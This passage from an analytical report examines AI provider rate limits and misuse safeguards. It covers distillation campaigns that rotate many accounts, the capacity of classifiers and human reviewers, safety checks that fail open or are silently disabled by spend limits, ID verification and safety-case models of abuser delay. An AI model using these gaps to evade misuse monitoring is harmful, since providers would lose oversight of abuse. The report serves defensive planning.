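| 3 weeks | 133 | 3 |

If the provider bans accounts quickly and sets a low limit, the abuser needs tens of thousands of accounts. Each one leaves a registration, a payment and a history of requests, so the provider has far more records to compare than it would with three accounts. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched request data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff.

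The number of accounts falls fiftyfold from the first column to the second. In practice, the spend cap now prevents much of that fall for small accounts. At 5.5 cents an exchange, an account in Anthropic's Start tier would reach its $500 monthly cap after about 9,100 exchanges, or 45 minutes at the full output limit. Collecting 16 million exchanges within a month would then take about 1,760 accounts, however slowly Anthropic banned them. In October 2025, spending was less of a constraint on abusers, because buying more credit immediately moved an account to a higher tier. For new customers, the monthly cap therefore now provides some of the restraint that the rate limit used to provide.

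Low limits most hinder people who want many answers but have only one account and no money to spend. Sending Gemini Flash 100,000 prompts, as many as in the campaign Google described, would have taken 400 days on one free account before Google cut the limit in December 2025, and nearly 14 years afterward.

No one knows how many people such limits discourage, because someone who gives up leaves nothing to investigate. Published cases overrepresent people whom the limits did not stop. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the "most notable and novel" it had found, not as typical misuse. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and investigations, so that sample too includes only people it caught.

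The same selection affects T, because a provider can calculate how long an account lasted only after finding it, and undetected accounts are still running. Published cases therefore probably understate both the average detection time and the volume that abusers obtain. Providers could reduce this error by publishing how long banned accounts had been active and how close they came to their limits.

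## What higher limits ask of downstream safety controls

After a request passes the rate limit, other safety controls act on it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible sequence for a hypothetical developer. A classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text, checks every request and rejects those it flags. If a request passes, the main model writes an answer, and a second classifier checks the request and answer together and can block the answer. The software logs every rejection. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and finally a ban. In the most serious cases, a person reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities.

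Anthropic applies this sequence to one account at a time. It also compares accounts with each other, which is how it connected many of the accounts in the distillation campaigns. Ten times as much traffic would strain some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | What it examines | What limits how much it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Every request and answer | Chips |
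| Comparison across accounts | Payments, timing and usage of many accounts | Computing, then analysts to check the matches |
| Suspensions and warnings | One account's log of rejections | Very little, because software applies a rule |
| Human review | Flagged requests and accounts | Trained staff |

Classifiers are the easiest safety control to expand as traffic grows. If they need 5% as much computing as the main model, a provider that adds 10,000 chips for the model needs another 500 for the classifiers, and it can order them all at the same time. The number of comparisons between accounts can grow faster than traffic, since 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs and 100,000 form about 5 billion. Software can avoid most of these comparisons by first grouping accounts that share something, such as a payment card. Reviewers are the slowest to add, because the provider has to hire and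 train them.

### An invented example of review load

A hypothetical provider receives 10 million requests a day, and its classifiers flag one in 10,000 for human review, which produces 1,000 cases a day. If each case takes ten minutes and each reviewer spends seven hours a day on cases, the provider needs about 24 reviewers. At 100 million requests a day and the same flag rate, the provider has 10,000 cases a day and needs about 240 reviewers.

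If the provider keeps its 24 reviewers, the backlog grows by 9,000 cases a day. After a week it reaches 63,000, and a new case at the back of the queue waits about two months. An abusive account could keep running at the higher rate for all that time unless software had already suspended it.

The provider can avoid this by making its flags more precise or by automating part of the review. Suppose 5% of the original flags involved real misuse.

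| Situation | Cases for reviewers each day | Real misuse among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million requests | 1,000 | 50 |
| 100 million requests, same classifiers | 10,000 | 500 |
| 100 million requests, more precise flags | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100 million requests, second automated check | 1,400 | 450 |

To keep the caseload at 1,000 without missing anything it used to catch, the provider has to raise the share of correct flags from 5% to 50%. The second automated check in the last row clears 90% of the harmless flags but also wrongly clears 10% of the harmful ones. This leaves 40% more cases than the original staff can handle and misses 50 cases of misuse a day, as many as the reviewers used to find.

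The provider could also ban every flagged account without human review, but with the original classifiers, it would ban 19 honest customers for every abuser.

When a limit rises tenfold, traffic usually rises by less than that, but abusers are more likely than other customers to use all of the new limit. If honest customers sent 20% more requests after a tenfold increase and abusers sent ten times as many, the invented provider's flags would rise from 1,000 to 1,640 a day, and about 30% of them would concern real misuse. Reviewers would have 64% more work, but a much smaller share of it would be spent on false alarms.

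Review time also depends on whether the extra traffic comes from old or new accounts. Twenty flags on twenty new accounts take much longer to review than twenty on one established account, where a reviewer can look at them together and compare them with the customer's history.

### Controls that application builders run

Much of a provider's traffic comes through other companies' products. A homework app with 20,000 students counts as one customer. If one student used the app to write scam messages, the requests would arrive under the app's name, and banning the app's account would cut off the other 19,999 students.

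Builders can enforce the per-user caps that OpenAI recommends with a hard stop or a manual review. If 0.5% of the students reach a daily cap, that is 100 people a day. A hard stop needs no staff, but it cuts off a student who is finishing a long project. Manual review at ten minutes per person takes about 17 hours a day, which is more than a small company can staff. A monthly cap would probably produce fewer cases, but it would let an abuser use a whole month's allowance in one afternoon.

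Builders can also set an alert for when their traffic stays close to a rate limit, but a higher limit makes this alert less useful for detecting theft. An app that normally uses 500,000 tokens a minute under a 1 million limit triggers the alert when its traffic roughly doubles. If the provider raises the limit to 10 million, traffic has to rise nearly twentyfold to trigger it. A spend alert set near the usual bill would work better.

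Many builders screen text with a second model, which has its own rate limits. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute each for Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5. A builder who uses Haiku to check both the request and the answer needs two Haiku requests for each Opus request, so the app can screen only 2,000 answers a minute. With the older Haiku 4.5, which is limited to 1,000 requests a minute, it can screen only 500. Raising the limit for Opus alone wouldn't help this builder unless the app stopped checking some of its traffic.

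The builder could put several users' texts into one check, but one failed check would then leave all of them unscreened.

### When the safety check fails

A builder has to decide in advance what the app does when the safety check returns an error. It can let the text through, which engineers call failing open, or block it, which they call failing closed.

Suppose an app handles 100,000 requests a day, the safety check is unavailable for 1% of them, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Failing open lets through one unscreened harmful request every ten days. Failing closed turns away about 1,000 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. For a homework app, failing open looks like the better choice.

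But this calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated to misuse. A check with its own rate limit is most likely to fail during a surge of traffic, which an abuser may be causing. The harm also varies by answer, since one scam message does little damage by itself but one set of instructions for a dangerous weapon could do a great deal.

How long the check stays unavailable depends on the error. If the cause is a temporary rate limit or an overload, the app can hold the user's text for a few seconds and try again. If the required wait is too long, OpenAI's programming libraries can return the error to the app, which must then either let the text through or block it.

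A spending limit can disable a safety check for weeks. Suppose a developer runs the check in a separate Anthropic workspace with a monthly spend limit. When that workspace reaches its limit, the check stops, but the main product keeps responding in another workspace. Anthropic generally returns a 400 error in this case, not the 429 it uses for rate limits and its own monthly caps. If the developer's program continues whenever the check returns an error, the app could run unscreened until the next month.

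Streaming makes blocking harder. Many apps show an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and a check that reads the whole answer can only finish after the user has seen most of it. The builder can hold back the text until the check finishes, but then the app feels slower.

Builders can set different policies for different uses when a safety check goes down. They could let ordinary questions through, save them and check them later, perhaps through a cheaper batch queue. A late check can't take back a harmful answer, but it can still lead to a ban. They could block bulk processing and automated social media posts until the check is working again, since even a short gap in screening could let through thousands of harmful items.

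### Higher limits in exchange for verification

A provider can also reduce the extra work by raising limits only for customers it has reason to trust. Anthropic does this with its Evaluation tier for new API organisations. Customers on this tier have lower limits and can't use the faster service Anthropic offers for its newest large models until they reach a higher tier.

Anthropic applied the same idea to subscriptions on 30 October 2026, when it removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its $200-a-month Ultra plan. According to *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026), which summarises the company's help page, Anthropic says it verifies accounts to prevent fraud and abuse. Its system does this automatically, using account and payment records among other factors. New subscribers also confirm a phone number when they pay, but this doesn't lift the limit by itself. Anthropic gives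 no fixed time for verification.

Most existing subscribers were in the first group to lose the limit, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic emails the others when it lifts theirs. 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026) adds that the weekly allowance is still ten times that of the cheaper Pro plan.

The weekly limit still applies, so the change affects only how quickly a subscriber can use the week's allowance. If that allowance filled six five-hour windows, an unverified subscriber would need more than 25 hours to use it all, because the sixth window couldn't start until then. A verified subscriber running many agents might use it all in an afternoon. The temporary limit therefore gives Anthropic about an extra day to notice a stolen card on the accounts it knows least about.

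Higher limits depend on payment as well as trust. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, subscribers to the $100 Max plan have a five-hour limit, and the page mentions no exemption for verified accounts. A Max customer who has paid regularly for years still has to pay twice as much to remove the limit.

A payment history is also weak evidence of what someone does with the model. It helps against stolen cards, which tend to fail or lead to complaints within weeks, but a well-funded company that wants to copy Claude can pay every bill on time. Verified accounts may become more valuable to thieves and resellers, so the provider has to keep watching them after it raises the limit.

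Identity documents are harder to fake than a payment history, and Anthropic has a separate programme that asks for them. According to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the company planned to request photo ID and selfies from 8 July 2026 when it suspected abuse or underage use. Persona, an outside company, handles the checks.

Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* raises the privacy objection. Depending on the method, Anthropic can store a scan of the user's ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the face. It adds that Anthropic had loosened its rules on sharing personal data with law enforcement, from requiring a formal subpoena to acting on a "good faith belief". If that is right, users have more reason to care about what data the company stores.

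The US government had blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a week before the checks were due to start, so its return didn't depend on them, although Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want the checks in order to bring both models back.

Others object that the checks will drive people away or shut them out. In *Identity verification on Claude*, a discussion that bathory started, a commenter who is not a US citizen called verification through Persona "incredibly off-putting" and thought it was enough to make them stop using Claude. People without a current passport or driving licence may be unable to verify their identity at all.

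Anthropic's design addresses some of this. If the blog post is accurate, most subscribers will never have to show an ID, because the company asks only when it suspects a problem. Ultra verification uses records that Anthropic mostly already has, and subscribers who haven't passed it keep their full weekly allowance.

According to the same post, API and corporate customers don't have to show ID. This protects their privacy, but it also means the ID checks don't address misuse through the API, where the limits are highest. The access objection is stronger for history-based verification like the Evaluation tier's. A new company or an independent safety tester can't speed up a process that depends on time passing, but Anthropic could help them by publishing how long it usually takes.

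### Limits in safety cases and official guidance

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue either that the model isn't capable of helping with serious harm, or that the developer's controls prevent people from using the model's dangerous abilities. A rate limit could support only the second kind, because it leaves the model's abilities unchanged.

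The example by Clymer and colleagues is also of the second kind, but its six safeguards do not include rate limits. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks users' identities, runs the classifiers, bans abusers, pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and updates the models every day to close those gaps.

Their choice of threat explains the omission. They consider a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In their example, experts judge that this person wouldn't benefit from more than three successful answers a day. Even Anthropic's old limit of 50 requests a minute allowed 72,000 a day. A limit low enough to stop this novice would make the API useless to everyone else.

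Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by the time they cost the abuser. If a novice needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. Getting around the safeguards adds *E(r)* days. The model then assumes that

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where each *p* is the chance of success after that many days, with or without the safeguards. Suppose the novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, which takes 20 days. If the developer bans the novice after every ten answers, the novice needs five replacement accounts. At three days each, these add 15 days, so the novice needs 35 days to reach the chance of success that would otherwise take 20. If opening a new account took only ten minutes, the bans would add less than an hour. Fewer people will persist for 35 days than for 20, and the developer estimates how many.

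This is also their framework's best argument for identity checks, since a ban is only a minor setback for an abuser who can easily open a new account.

Repeated attempts can raise the chance of defeating a safeguard, so a tighter limit could still increase *E(r)*. The developer could measure this by applying customers' limits to its red team, the people it pays to try to get around the safeguards.

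The safety case also includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place as long as the model is available. A provider that keeps serving the model when its safeguards are down would find this claim hard to defend. Even a brief gap matters for this threat, because someone who needs only three answers a day could get them in a minute.

The developer gives itself a month to fix a serious weakness. In one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after someone published a general way around the safeguards, so a one-month deadline was short enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long for harm that takes only a few days, and they leave such threats to later work. They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

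Rate limits would matter much more in a safety case about distillation or mass-produced scams, where the abuser benefits from every additional answer. The assumption of three useful answers a day does not hold in those cases, and a limit directly restricts how much harm one account can do. The US agencies' advisory on distillation treats rate limits this way, while the European Union's code of practice treats them as a possible obstacle to safety testing.

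### A cap at the receiving end

People who receive AI-written material can limit how much they accept. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two new submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who went far beyond it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain.

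arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every 4.5 submissions. By contrast, the invented provider's reviewers saw one request in 10,000. arXiv can't get close to that rate by buying chips, because people still have to handle the tickets.

A cap on submissions works regardless of which model wrote the paper. If one AI provider tightened its limits, authors could switch to another, but arXiv would still limit them to two submissions a month.

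The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every co-author, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A team of ten could still submit 20 papers a month. Per-account rate limits have the same weakness, but finding a willing co-author is harder than opening another account.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get real results in days instead of months. Rejected papers also count toward the total, so a mistaken rejection uses up half the month's allowance. arXiv replies that the cap is a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what authors should do. In saying so, arXiv partly concedes the point, since it set the cap before deciding how many papers a person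 can reasonably write with AI.

Submissions rose again in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If everyone kept to the cap, at least 21,076 different people submitted papers that month. Most of the growth may therefore come from many people each submitting one or two papers, which a per-person cap can't do much to limit.

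The increase is smaller than it looks, because October has an extra day. Submissions per day rose from about 1,345 to 1,360, or 1%, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the growth, but submissions vary from month to month for other reasons, and one month of data isn't enough to tell.
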